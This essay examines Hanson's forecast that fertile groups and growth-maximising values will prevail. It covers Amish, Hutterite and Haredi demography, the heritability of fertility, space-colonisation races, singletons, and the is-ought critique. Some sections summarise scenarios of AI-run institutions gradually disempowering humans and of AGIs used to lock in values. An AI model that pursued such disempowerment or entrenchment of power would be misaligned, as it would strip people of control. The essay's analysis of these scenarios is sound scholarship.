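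In 2009 Hanson gave the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as examples of fast-growing groups, but the Mormons have since lost much of their lead. Religion News Service's *US Gen Zers and millennials are leaving the LDS church, data confirms* reports that 70% of Americans raised in the church and born before 1960 stayed in it, against 49% of those born since 1980. At the lower rate, Mormon women would need about 4.3 children each to keep their numbers steady without converts. Pew's 2014 survey found an average of 3.4 among those aged 40 to 59, and families have probably become smaller since. According to NPR's *Latter-day Saints are having fewer children* (2025), the share of Mormon women aged 18 to 45 with a child at home fell from about 70% in 2008 to 59% in 2022, in line with the country as a whole.

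The Hutterites, who live in communal farming colonies, had about ten children per woman around 1950, and demographers used them as the benchmark for high fertility. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 544 colonies from a 2024 directory, up from 483 in a 2009 study. If colonies have stayed the same size, the Hutterite population now doubles about every 87 years, which still narrowly meets Hanson's test of one doubling a century.

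Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a much larger group, and the data on them separate the effect of people leaving from that of smaller families. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million Haredim, 12.9% of the population. Births and deaths alone would make their population grow by 3.85% a year. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave and a few outsiders join, which reduces growth to 3.45% and lengthens the doubling time only from 18 years to 20.

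Family size matters more. Haredi women now have 6.2 children on average, the lowest figure in 40 years. Regev and Miletzky project 5.1 million Haredim in 2065 if that average holds, and 3.8 million if it is five over the period. Under the lower projection, the population would double every 26 years. Regev and Miletzky attribute the fall in family size mainly to the cost of living and to women taking up more demanding jobs. Young people are also marrying later.

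Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, report a larger population, 1.45 million, growing by 4.2% a year. They also find that fertility has declined, from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. If that decline continued at the same pace, Haredi fertility would fall to replacement around the end of this century. This projection deserves little trust, but it uses the same method as the projection that the Amish will reach 8 billion in 286 years.

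The Haredim also don't meet Hanson's condition that parents pay close to the real cost of their children. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and a third of Haredi families are poor. Their households pay a third as much as other households in income tax, social security and health insurance. Other Israelis can subsidize them while they are an eighth of the country, but that would be harder if they were nearly a quarter, as the 6.2-child projection has them in 2065.

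Living apart from the wider society does not fully protect a group from that society's trends. *How Long Until We're All Amish?*, a 2018 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, found that Amish birth rates around Geauga County, Ohio, had fallen closely in step with the national rate, though from a higher level, even though most Amish do not use modern contraception. Arenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in India, where fertility was falling in all 16 groups of women they compared, divided by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence.

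Hanson accepts much of this. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he doubts that today's fertile subcultures can sustain net growth while so many of their young people leave. He concludes that the winners will be groups that combine large families with enough isolation to keep their young. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he calls Amish-like cultures the most likely way for fertility to rise again. He also allows that some will assimilate, as he thinks the Mormons did, and that the declining majority may force its own culture on the rest. A reader objected that 300 million Amish could not live in small farming communities in the United States, and that moving to cities would expose them to the culture they now avoid. Some of that pressure already exists, since the Amish say they start new settlements partly for cheap farmland and specialised work off the farm.

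A few groups are known to have *pF* well above 1. If one of them stays there for several centuries, arithmetic implies that it will eventually dominate. Whether any of them will stay there is conjecture, and the record is mixed. But one success is enough for Hanson's argument, and new groups keep forming, so he could still be right even if the Mormons, the Hutterites and the Haredim all fail to keep *pF* that high.

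### How far children inherit family size

Selection could also work in the general population, without a separate sect, if the desire for children is partly genetic. Heritability is the usual measure of this, and McCloskey also relied on it in her case against Clark.

Collins and Page (2018) built a world forecast on it in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Published estimates for countries with low birth rates mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and they used 0.3. Their model relies on the fact that large families supply more than their share of the next generation. If one couple has one child and another has five, the average couple has three, but the average child comes from a family of more than four. In symbols, fertility changes each generation by

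Δ*f* = *h*²(*θ* − *f*),

where *f* is the average number of children per woman, *θ* is the average size of the family that a child comes from, and *h*² is heritability. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events. In that distribution *θ* is always exactly *f* + 1. So fertility rises by *h*², or 0.3 children per woman, in every generation, whatever level it starts from. Three generations are enough to take Europe from about 1.6 to their median forecast of 2.46 by the end of this century. For the world they forecast 2.21, against 1.82 without heritability.

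The model does not account for the possibility that culture will keep lowering the number of children people want, which is the point in dispute. Its projections have been poor so far. It implied a rise of about 0.1 children per woman in Europe over the decade to 2024, but the European Union's rate fell by about 0.2. Collins and Page warned that cultural change could alter the result.

The figure of 0.3 is uncertain. *The Biodemography of Fertility* collects heritability estimates for women's number of children that range from 0.24 among Swedes born in 1915–1929 to 0.43 among Danes born in 1880–1890. Collins and Page add that heritability was close to zero in populations with traditionally high birth rates. Heritability depends on people's surroundings as well as their genes. For example, a gene that makes people careless with contraception has no effect on family size where contraception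 is unavailable.

Most of these numbers come from comparing identical with fraternal twins. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* notes that twin studies leave out only children, who are common in low-fertility families, and assume that fraternal twins' surroundings are as similar as identical twins'. The study instead compared the DNA of unrelated women in Britain and the Netherlands, and found that common genetic variants explained about 10% of the variation in family size. This figure is probably too low because the method misses rare variants. With a heritability of 0.1 instead of 0.3, EU fertility would take about 230 years instead of 75 to rise from its present rate to replacement, assuming that nothing else pushed it down.

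Hanson discusses both papers in *How Long Will Population Fall?*. He finds it suspicious that this kind of selection is supposed to take effect soon when it did not rescue the declining Greeks and Romans and has not reversed two centuries of falling births. One of the model's two authors replied under the post that anyone who expects a long decline must instead explain how culture can keep overcoming an effect that accumulates every generation. Hanson expects selection to win in the long run, but he is more doubtful than many of his colleagues that it will win soon.

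### Wanting descendants on purpose

*This is the Dream Time* predicts that adaptive behaviour will return, but gives little detail about what people will then care about. Hanson addressed this in a 2021 essay, *On Evolved Values*, which predicts that, after enough further evolution, our descendants will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

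Hanson argues that human desires, many of them about sex, status and comfort, are largely evolved rules of behaviour like those described earlier. Such rules can fail in new surroundings. Contraception, for example, lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children, but a creature that knew it wanted descendants could still reason about how to get them. He therefore expects creatures with this explicit aim to outcompete those that follow the rules once environments become varied enough.

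The argument applies to any population whose members copy themselves, pass on their differences, and copy at different rates, with or without DNA. If programs could earn money and rent computers on which to run more copies, those that spent their earnings on copies would become more numerous than those that spent them on something else. If reasoning about copies helped, programs that did so would spread faster still. Hanson applies the same logic to cases where whole communities or work teams reproduce as units.

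Hanson also thinks that politics would change how people pursue descendants, but not stop them from pursuing them. Where mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection favours people who are good at pleasing mobs. If a democratic world government decided who may have children, selection would favour families skilled at influencing that government, and under a dictator it would favour those who gain the dictator's favour. In each case, people would seek approval in order to have descendants. Hanson recognises that the argument fails if a government enforces equal family sizes so strictly that influence brings no advantage. He sees no way out except to stop evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks the drawbacks of that are too great.

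The essay also responds to people who hope to live on through their influence. Someone whose actions make the colour purple more popular has not won the evolutionary contest if the other traits that lead them to promote purple are dying out, because purple will also decline once its promoters have.

This prediction is conjecture, and has weaker support than the claim that fertile groups will spread. Selection acts on behaviour, so it will favour an explicit wish for descendants only if that wish leads people to behave more adaptively than inherited rules do. Someone who plans for great-grandchildren finds out very late, if ever, whether the plan worked. In Nunn's model, described above, copying one's elders does well when the world seldom changes. Hanson expects the distant future to be slow and stable, with most things worth knowing already known, so inherited rules might work quite well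 there. He could reply that descendants scattered among the stars will face very different local conditions, but that would help his case only if those conditions changed faster than local traditions could adjust.

Today's fastest-growing groups also give the prediction little support. The Amish want to obey God and live apart from the world, and the Haredim organise their lives around Torah study and rabbinic authority. Their large families follow from these religious commitments, without anyone having to aim for as many descendants as possible. Hanson himself allows that there may be stable arrangements in which the behaviour that maximises reproduction also serves some other set of values, though he doubts they would last.

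### Competition among institutions

Families pass on values over generations, but a firm can change its methods or go bankrupt within a year. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition among firms, states and cultures could push human preferences aside much faster, without anyone having more or fewer children. Something that doubled every year would take a little over 14 years to complete the 14.3 doublings in the Amish example.

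They hold that these institutions have served people reasonably well largely because the institutions needed them. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and people spend their wages on things they want, so firms profit by making those things. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

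If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that does not, and a government that keeps to human analysts and soldiers will fear falling behind its rivals. Each change also makes the next harder to resist, because companies that grow rich through automation can lobby against limits on it, and citizens who live on state payments have little leverage over the state. All of this could happen without any AI system being hostile or anyone planning the outcome.

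The argument about culture comes closest to Hanson's. Customs and ideas spread by copying, and until now people have done the copying. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, as the cattle-killing prophecy lost its hold once the Xhosa starved. Kulveit and colleagues call this an imperfect guardrail. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, an ideology could go on spreading while it harmed the people exposed to it.

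This is selection, but it need not restore the values that Hanson has in mind, because it favours institutions that are willing to do without people. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans remain wealthy and may keep every value they now hold, while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards zero. They compare this with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions may be flourishing although they have little power in the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

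The pressure on firms to automate is observable, but the claim that they will automate completely is conjecture. Laws that bind every competitor can remove the penalty for restraint, as the British Factory Acts did when they limited child labour in all textile mills. Kulveit and colleagues reply that states compete too, and a state that needs its citizens less has less reason to protect them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give people time to write laws restraining automation, though firms and governments would have the same reasons to automate when progress resumed.

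## Whether present values could survive competition

Hanson's forecast assumes that people who spend resources on anything other than growth fall behind people who don't. Even if that is true, present values might survive. The people who hold them could grow as fast as anyone while the competition lasts and spend their gains afterwards. Or everyone could accept rules under which faster growth brings no advantage.

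### The price of a small diversion

Suppose two lineages, which could be families, firms or colonies together with all their successors, start at the same size and could each grow by 2% a year. The reinvestors put everything back into growth. The spenders divert 5% of their growth to music and looking after strangers, so they grow by 1.9%. Their size relative to the reinvestors halves about every 690 years. Nobody would notice this within a lifetime, but after 7,000 years the spenders would be about a thousandth of the reinvestors' size.

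The loss depends on the total amount of growth, however long it takes. If the reinvestors multiply their size by *G*, a lineage that diverts a share *s* of its growth ends up at *G*^(−*s*) of their size. With *s* at 5%, a millionfold expansion halves the lineage's relative size. An expansion by a factor of 10^70, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy, would leave it at about one part in 3,200. With *s* at 1%, it would still be a fifth of the reinvestors' size. Since growth has to end, as Hanson himself argues, a value that diverts a small enough share of growth can keep real influence.

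The values that concern Hanson slow population growth much more. A population that doubles every 20 years, as the Amish have done, grows by about 3.5% a year. One with the current American fertility rate and no immigration would eventually shrink by about 1% a year. At those rates, the low-fertility group's size relative to the faster-growing group halves every 16 years.

### Growing now and spending later

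A patient lineage might love music as much as the spenders do but reinvest everything until expansion ends. It would grow by 2% a year and lose nothing in the meantime. Music is its final value, wanted for its own sake, while growth is only an instrumental value, wanted as a means. Selection acts on behaviour, and while the expansion lasts this lineage behaves exactly like one that wants growth for its own sake.

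Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, traces this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman. In 2012 Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build and launch more probes at each star they reach. Each probe must carry a vast amount of data anyway, including designs and star charts, so an instruction to start creating happy lives later might add only a billionth to it. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, and Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

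Because the universe is expanding, no probe can catch up with the most distant galaxies. Shulman put the reachable ones within a few billion light years, and over that distance a handicap of a trillionth would not matter. If the reachable universe were endless, even that handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them. A civilisation that consumed resources as it expanded, and so travelled 5% more slowly, would be 500 million light years behind by the time its rival had travelled 10 billion.

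Hanson agreed in the comments that a group could end up with a large share if it first competed as hard as everyone else, and then used only places that had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But he wrote that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

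The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good* that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals, whatever they ultimately want to do with what they gain. He concluded that selection favours patience but not selfishness as such. For example, patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about later generations may have more children as a way to influence them.

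Evolution has not worked like this so far, and Christiano gave two reasons. Animals, including humans, mostly follow short-range drives, so selection favoured drives that happened to lead to food, mates and territory. Humans also cannot copy their values into their children. A charitable foundation has a similar problem, because it can grow only by hiring, and new staff gradually pull its aims back towards those of the population it recruits from. Both obstacles would disappear if people could build organisations or machines that planned far ahead and passed on their goals intact.

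People's attempts to be patient over long periods have had mixed results. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, on condition that they lend the money to young tradesmen and let most of the interest build up for 200 years. He calculated that Boston's fund would grow to about £4 million. Both funds lasted the full term, but in 1990 Boston's held only about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million.

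Systems with stable goals may be less efficient than systems whose goals change, and may lose to them before patience becomes an advantage. A reader of Christiano's post raised this objection, which may be the main difficulty. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory first. He agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance of people handling this well at more than 50% but less than 90%.

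### When the spending starts

Once nobody can expand without taking territory from a neighbour, a lineage that has reinvested its resources until then can start using them for other things it values. It holds as much as the lineages that keep reinvesting, but whether it keeps its share depends on how many resources defence requires. If a small garrison can hold a star system against a large attack, the lineage can devote nearly everything to music. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, the others can put their resources into weapons, and the lineage has to arm too or lose what it has, so competition resumes through weapons instead of colonies.

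Assadi therefore treats the patient strategy as dependent on a strong defensive advantage. A possible precedent is the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who kept foraging after farmers had taken the fertile land on the major continents, because for a long time no farmer could reach them by sea. Shulman expected the great distances between stars to protect colonies in a similar way. If they did not, he suggested, a threatened civilisation could quickly use up its resources on the lives it wanted, though it would lose the chance to wait for a colder universe, where the same energy would support more computation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, was struck by how confidently people tell him that war in space favours the defender, when nobody has any experience of it.

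The patient lineage must also judge when the race is over. At 2% growth a year, its size doubles every 35 years, so stopping 35 years too early leaves it with half of what it could have had, and stopping 350 years too early leaves it with a thousandth. Stopping too late only causes a delay, so a careful lineage will always have a reason to wait a little longer.

Until then, its members live much as growth maximisers do. In Shulman's version the wait could be short in some places, since those well behind the frontier can turn to happy lives while the frontier moves on. Human families would have to wait very long. A couple who love quiet and travel would need to have as many children as the Amish do, persuade those children to do the same, and hope that some distant generation will still want quiet and travel when it can finally have them.

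### Values that cannot wait

Patience protects only values that concern the distant future. Christiano recognised that most people's preferences today are about what happens to them soon, and he expected those preferences to lose nearly all their influence. The remaining values would be closer to people's stated moral views. He thought a future shaped by them might be about ten times worse, by his own standards, than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

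Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, is more doubtful. He accepts that altruists who plan strategically could survive, but expects them to remain a minority. He argues that much of today's kindness comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and that competition would remove them. Patient egoists would do just as well as patient altruists, because someone who expects to live for a billion years has a selfish reason to care about the far future. He is also unsure whether concern for events a million years away gives anyone an advantage over a corporation that plans shrewdly over a shorter period. He thinks that if Hanson's dreamtime forecast is right, concern for the powerless will probably fade.

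Other values restrict how people may act at any time, so they cannot be postponed. A lineage that refuses to lie, conquer or make its workers suffer must do so during the competition, when refusing may put it at the greatest disadvantage. Carlsmith lists several such handicaps. Good people may have to protect frail human bodies and may spend resources to keep their descendants' values from drifting, while their rivals need not do either. Much of what Hanson expects to disappear is of this kind. People who value democracy, for example, want to vote in the next election, not only after the galaxy has been settled.

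Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival like the Locusts, which wants resources only to spread. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The patient lineage cannot fully copy this, since it would have nothing left for its own goals. Bargaining does not help either, because the Locusts have no use for the resources they would save by slowing down. Two lineages that each want to use the galaxy for something besides spreading can both gain by agreeing to slow down.

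Shulman's partial answer was that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, wherever the extra speed won them more than it used up. As the reachable universe filled up, speed would win less and less, and nobody would have a reason to burn the last stars they reached. How much the Locusts gain before then depends on how many resources it takes to go slightly faster near the physical limit, which nobody knows. If it takes few, the Eudaimonians can save a good part of the universe for other ends by being patient, but if it takes many, the Locusts take most of it.

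### Changing what wins

Coordination could protect values that cannot be postponed, because it changes which lineages do best. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which people run their minds as software and can copy them at will. In one of his scenarios, these minds find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language and finally decision-making from specialist modules, until nobody in a rich and busy society is conscious. In another, the workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work.

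Bostrom contrasts "eudaemonic" agents, who want to keep some time for humour, love, games and art, with agents that maximise their own fitness. The eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and die out. They might instead keep everything they have while others take the rest of the universe. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the resources others took could have supported lives worth living. He sees no strong reason to rule out either scenario, but does not say that either is likely.

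He doubts that a society could stop fitness maximisers from appearing. Error-correcting codes could make copies exact, but minds also change by learning, growing and combining with other minds, and a society that banned all of this would stop developing. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. He also doubts that the market would protect the eudaemonic agents, even if many people wanted them to survive. Stronger rivals could rob them or capture the government, their descendants might lose interest, and each sympathiser would be tempted to leave the funding to others.

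Bostrom therefore proposes taxing the activities that threaten eudaemonic life and subsidising those that constitute it. The tax could be very small. If the reinvestors and the spenders have equal wealth, moving 0.05% of the reinvestors' wealth to the spenders each year would bring both to 1.95% growth, provided that the spenders invest the transfer.

The difficulty is that everyone has to pay the tax. An outside power made up only of reinvestors would still grow by 2%, and the taxed society's relative size would halve about every 1,400 years. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that provides for its own enforcement. He acknowledges that creating one might also let an oppressive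 regime become global and permanent.

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose because he assumes they spend resources on what they value right away instead of saving them. Patient agents could do without taxes and subsidies if some authority kept Locusts from arising and protected everyone's property once expansion ended. That is a smaller task than managing all of evolution, but the authority would still need power over everyone who might produce Locusts.

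Assadi points out that groups sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day, and enforced the system themselves. Many countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But rivals who agree to hold back must be able to check on each other. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write innocent-looking software for verifying the dismantling of nuclear weapons. The winning program could have passed off an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

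Assadi uses these possibilities to set a minimum probability for an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Avoiding it requires a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong defensive advantage, so the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three are missing. Assadi gives no figures, but if there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 60% chance that defence then gives no protection, the minimum is about 22%. To dismiss Hanson's forecast, one would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

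### Fixing values in place

Coordination also has to last, and some recent work argues that AI could make it last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that no ruler has yet controlled the distant future because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could remove these limits.

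A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and store copies of that AGI in many places. As the AGIs in daily use learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Rulers might also live indefinitely as software, and a government could design new citizens who approved of it, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty by similar means.

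*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, defines a lock-in of values as an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to leave it. MacAskill, who draws on this paper, estimates that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. For example, a government that was secure for ten years might use that time to develop the tools to stay secure for a hundred.

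Locking in present values would require AGIs that keep their goals under pressure, which developers cannot yet guarantee. It would also require an absence of dangerous rivals, either because one power dominates or because defence is strong. Under those conditions, a value would survive even if it left its holders with fewer descendants. The dreamtime would still end as a period of open choice, but those values would outlast it.

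Lock-in, though, protects the values of whoever holds power at the time, and these may not be the values most people hold now. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even a kinder government might end moral progress by designing its successors' morals, if that progress depends partly on new generations judging their elders afresh. MacAskill allows for locking in values that include a way of revising themselves, which might preserve more of what people now care about. But every revision rule leaves some room for drift, and a very strict rule brings back the problem of Bostrom's fossil.

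### Decay and outside rivals

Hanson sees a strong government as the only way to stop evolution, but he gives two drawbacks in his 2021 post on Overcoming Bias. The civilisation might decay, and it would be safe from selection only until it met others. He had developed the point about decay two weeks earlier in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021). Some systems, such as the biosphere and industries with many competing firms, keep innovating even though their parts tend to decay. Animals age and die. Programmers patch large software systems until every change disturbs something else, and then start again from scratch. Laws grow more tangled, although a ruler occasionally simplifies them, as Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. A world government might decay in the same way, with no competitor to replace it.

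These are analogies, and Hanson ends the post with questions, including whether a simple, modular government could avoid decay. Some of his cases are weaker than they look. One study he cites found that older firms are no more likely to die than young ones. Another, added in 2023, found that premodern states' risk of collapse rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. Software decays largely because hardware and customers' needs keep changing, a cause that should matter less in the stable distant future Hanson expects. A world government could also let firms and cities compete freely and ban only competition that threatens what it protects.

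Such a government would still find it hard to last long enough, and selection would resume if it fell. With a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of surviving for about 6,900 years, which is longer than recorded history. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below one in 1.4 million. Assadi observes that even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth will support life.

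The prospect of outside rivals is a weaker objection. Hanson has in mind "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand quickly and transform the space they occupy. Carlsmith agrees that a civilisation that suppressed competition would lose to fully grown power maximisers, or get caught in an arms race with them, but he guesses that life is too rare for anyone else to be within reach. Even on Hanson's estimates, a meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away, and values that lasted that long would hardly count as a passing anomaly.

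Hanson has since described a danger that is nearly the opposite of decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he doubts that existing forms of government could manage a whole world, but thinks futarchy might. Futarchy is his proposal that voters choose measurable goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If such a world government were told to preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, it might block every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. A world authority that wanted to protect present values would therefore have to keep birth rates near replacement, which governments such as Singapore's have so far failed to do, as well as keep rivals out.

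## Does a forecast that a value will win give a reason to adopt it?

Imagine a country of 50 million people, one million of whom belong to a strict religious creed. The creed teaches that the state should forbid all other worship and punish anyone who leaves the faith. Its members have large families and few of them leave, so their number doubles every 25 years, while the rest of the population stays at 49 million. If nothing changes, believers will be the majority after about 140 years. A tolerant citizen checks this arithmetic, accepts it, and wonders whether she ought to give up her belief in tolerance. She might reason like this:

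1. Values that make their holders multiply faster than other people eventually prevail.
2. The creed's values make believers multiply faster than their tolerant neighbours.
3. The creed's values, including its intolerance, will therefore prevail.
4. People should therefore adopt the creed's values now.

The premises describe what happens. They may be false, since young people may leave, birth rates may fall and governments may intervene. But even if they are true, they don't state what people should do, as the conclusion does. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" in this way without explaining the change.

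The missing premise is that people should adopt whatever values will prevail. Adding it makes the conclusion follow, but it is a moral claim, which no census can support. It is also hard to believe once stated openly. On this premise, a Dane who expected in 1940 that Germany would win the war should have become a Nazi, then stopped being one as the forecasts changed.

Hanson did not argue this way in 2009, though his references to delusions and clear-headedness can make the return of adaptive values sound like correcting an error. Other writers have come much closer to asserting the premise, which philosophers have criticized for over a century.

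### Spencer, Moore and Huxley

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Herbert Spencer linked better conduct to more evolved conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, he thought evolution was heading towards a goal, the greatest "totality of life", which meant richness of thought, feeling and action as well as length of life. At its highest stage, people would live in permanently peaceful societies and thrive without hindering one another.

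Spencer would therefore have condemned the creed. By his standard, persecutors are less evolved than their tolerant neighbours, however many children they have. But Darwin's theory does not rank them this way. Natural selection has no goal and favours whatever leaves more descendants in the conditions of the time. Spencer could look to evolution for moral guidance only because he had built his own ideals into his account of where it was going. Without those ideals, we have only a forecast of who will multiply, in this case the creed's followers.

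In the "Naturalistic Ethics" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore could not find Spencer's argument for moving from "more evolved" to "better". Spencer argued at length that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, then claimed to have shown that they are morally approved, as if the two were the same. Moore acknowledged that Spencer elsewhere said more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole, which makes pleasure the standard and evolution at most a sign of where to find it.

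Moore thought that people made this mistake partly because they respected evolution as a law of nature, like gravity. He replied that selection is lawlike, but the development of humans from simpler creatures was a historical event that depended on particular conditions, and in other conditions the same law could lead to human extinction. He also recalled that Europeans took their survival at the expense of Native Americans as a sign that they were the "higher" race. Moore commented, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

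Moore's wider theory is more disputed. He held that "good" names a simple quality that nobody can define, and he called attempts to define it in natural terms the naturalistic fallacy. Many later philosophers think moral facts are natural facts of some kind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even they have usually been wary of drawing moral conclusions from evolutionary history. Someone who believes that "good" just means "helps people flourish" still has to show that the creed does this, and its growth rate alone doesn't show it.

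Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley had already made two of these points in *Evolution and Ethics*, his 1893 Oxford lecture. He said that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist, and that learning how moral feelings evolved gives nobody a new reason to prefer them to immoral ones, which also evolved. He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misleading, because "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Likewise, the creed is the fittest in a country where other couples have two children each and the law lets believers raise their children as they please.

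Huxley went further and said that society progresses by combating the "cosmic process" of struggle and survival. He overstated his case when he described virtuous conduct as opposed in all respects to the conduct that succeeds in that struggle, since parents who look after their children behave well and also leave more descendants. Winning doesn't make a value wrong, any more than it makes it right. The creed's members may also nurse each other's sick, and the citizen can admire that even though it helps the creed grow.

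John Dewey's 1898 reply to Huxley, also titled *Evolution and Ethics*, rejected the split between nature and morality. Dewey argued that people's environment includes their institutions, so in a well-run society cooperative people may well be the fittest. In the citizen's country, laws on schooling, child benefits and the right to leave a religion affect how fast the creed grows. Voters can change these laws, but first they have to decide which ways of life to encourage. Huxley's 1894 Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics* similarly compared society to a garden in which the gardener protects plants that would otherwise lose to the native weeds. A gardener who knows which plants would win if left alone can judge how much work there is to do, but still has to decide what to grow.

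### Siding with tomorrow's rulers

Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, examined the same inference in politics. He criticised the belief, which he found in Marxism and called moral futurism, that history is moving towards a known outcome and that this outcome sets the moral standard. The older doctrine of moral positivism holds that whatever standards exist are the right ones, and so that might is right. Moral futurism, he argued, only replaces present might with future might, so that "coming might is right". Under either doctrine, nobody can criticise the society that sets the standard. Someone who accepted moral futurism could not even ask whether the predicted outcome would be bad.

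She would also need to know which future counts. Popper pointed out that the future might start tomorrow or in 500 years. Suppose the creed takes power after 140 years, and 200 years later its members tire of persecution and become tolerant. Intolerance is then right if she looks 200 years ahead but wrong if she looks 500. She could say that only the final outcome matters, but then the last people alive would decide what was right for everyone before them.

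Popper also observed that the present is the future of the past. If later values set the standard for earlier people, a futurist in 1700 should have adopted the values of today's rich societies. Hanson expects those values to disappear, and by the same standard they would then stop being right.

Popper thought people found the doctrine attractive because it is hard to trust one's own conscience and to resist joining the winning side. That may be true, but a cowardly motive doesn't make a conclusion false, so the stronger objections are the missing premise and the arbitrary date. Popper also doubted that anyone could predict the course of history. Sandberg (2021) says in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk about long-range forecasting, that this criticism goes too far in places. The moral objection doesn't depend on Popper's doubt, because it would apply equally to a perfect forecast.

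Few people would say outright that the winners are right because they win. More often they rely on a milder claim: that correct values tend to win, that nobody has to hold on to a value that can't last, or that the winners will be happy or approve of what happened.

### Do correct values tend to win?

People who talk about being "on the right side of history" often seem to mean that future opinion is evidence about what is right. Green (2018), in *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that this is the best way to understand the phrase. Higher-order evidence bears on how well someone is reasoning or on the state of their evidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Higher-Order Evidence*). For example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that the thin air at her altitude has probably impaired her judgment. She has learned nothing new about the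 fuel, but she should trust her calculation less. Similarly, someone might trust their moral judgment less if they learned that nearly everyone will one day disagree with them.

Green models such appeals as a kind of imagined election. The value of a large vote depends on how far the voters think for themselves. If 1,001 people judge a question independently, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. If they all repeat what one teacher told them, and the teacher has a 51% chance of being right, so does their unanimous verdict. Children who learn the creed at home and face punishment for leaving it are much closer to the second group.

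The same point applies to the forecast itself. By the ordinary rules of probability,

odds that the creed is correct, given that it wins = earlier odds × P(wins if correct) / P(wins if mistaken).

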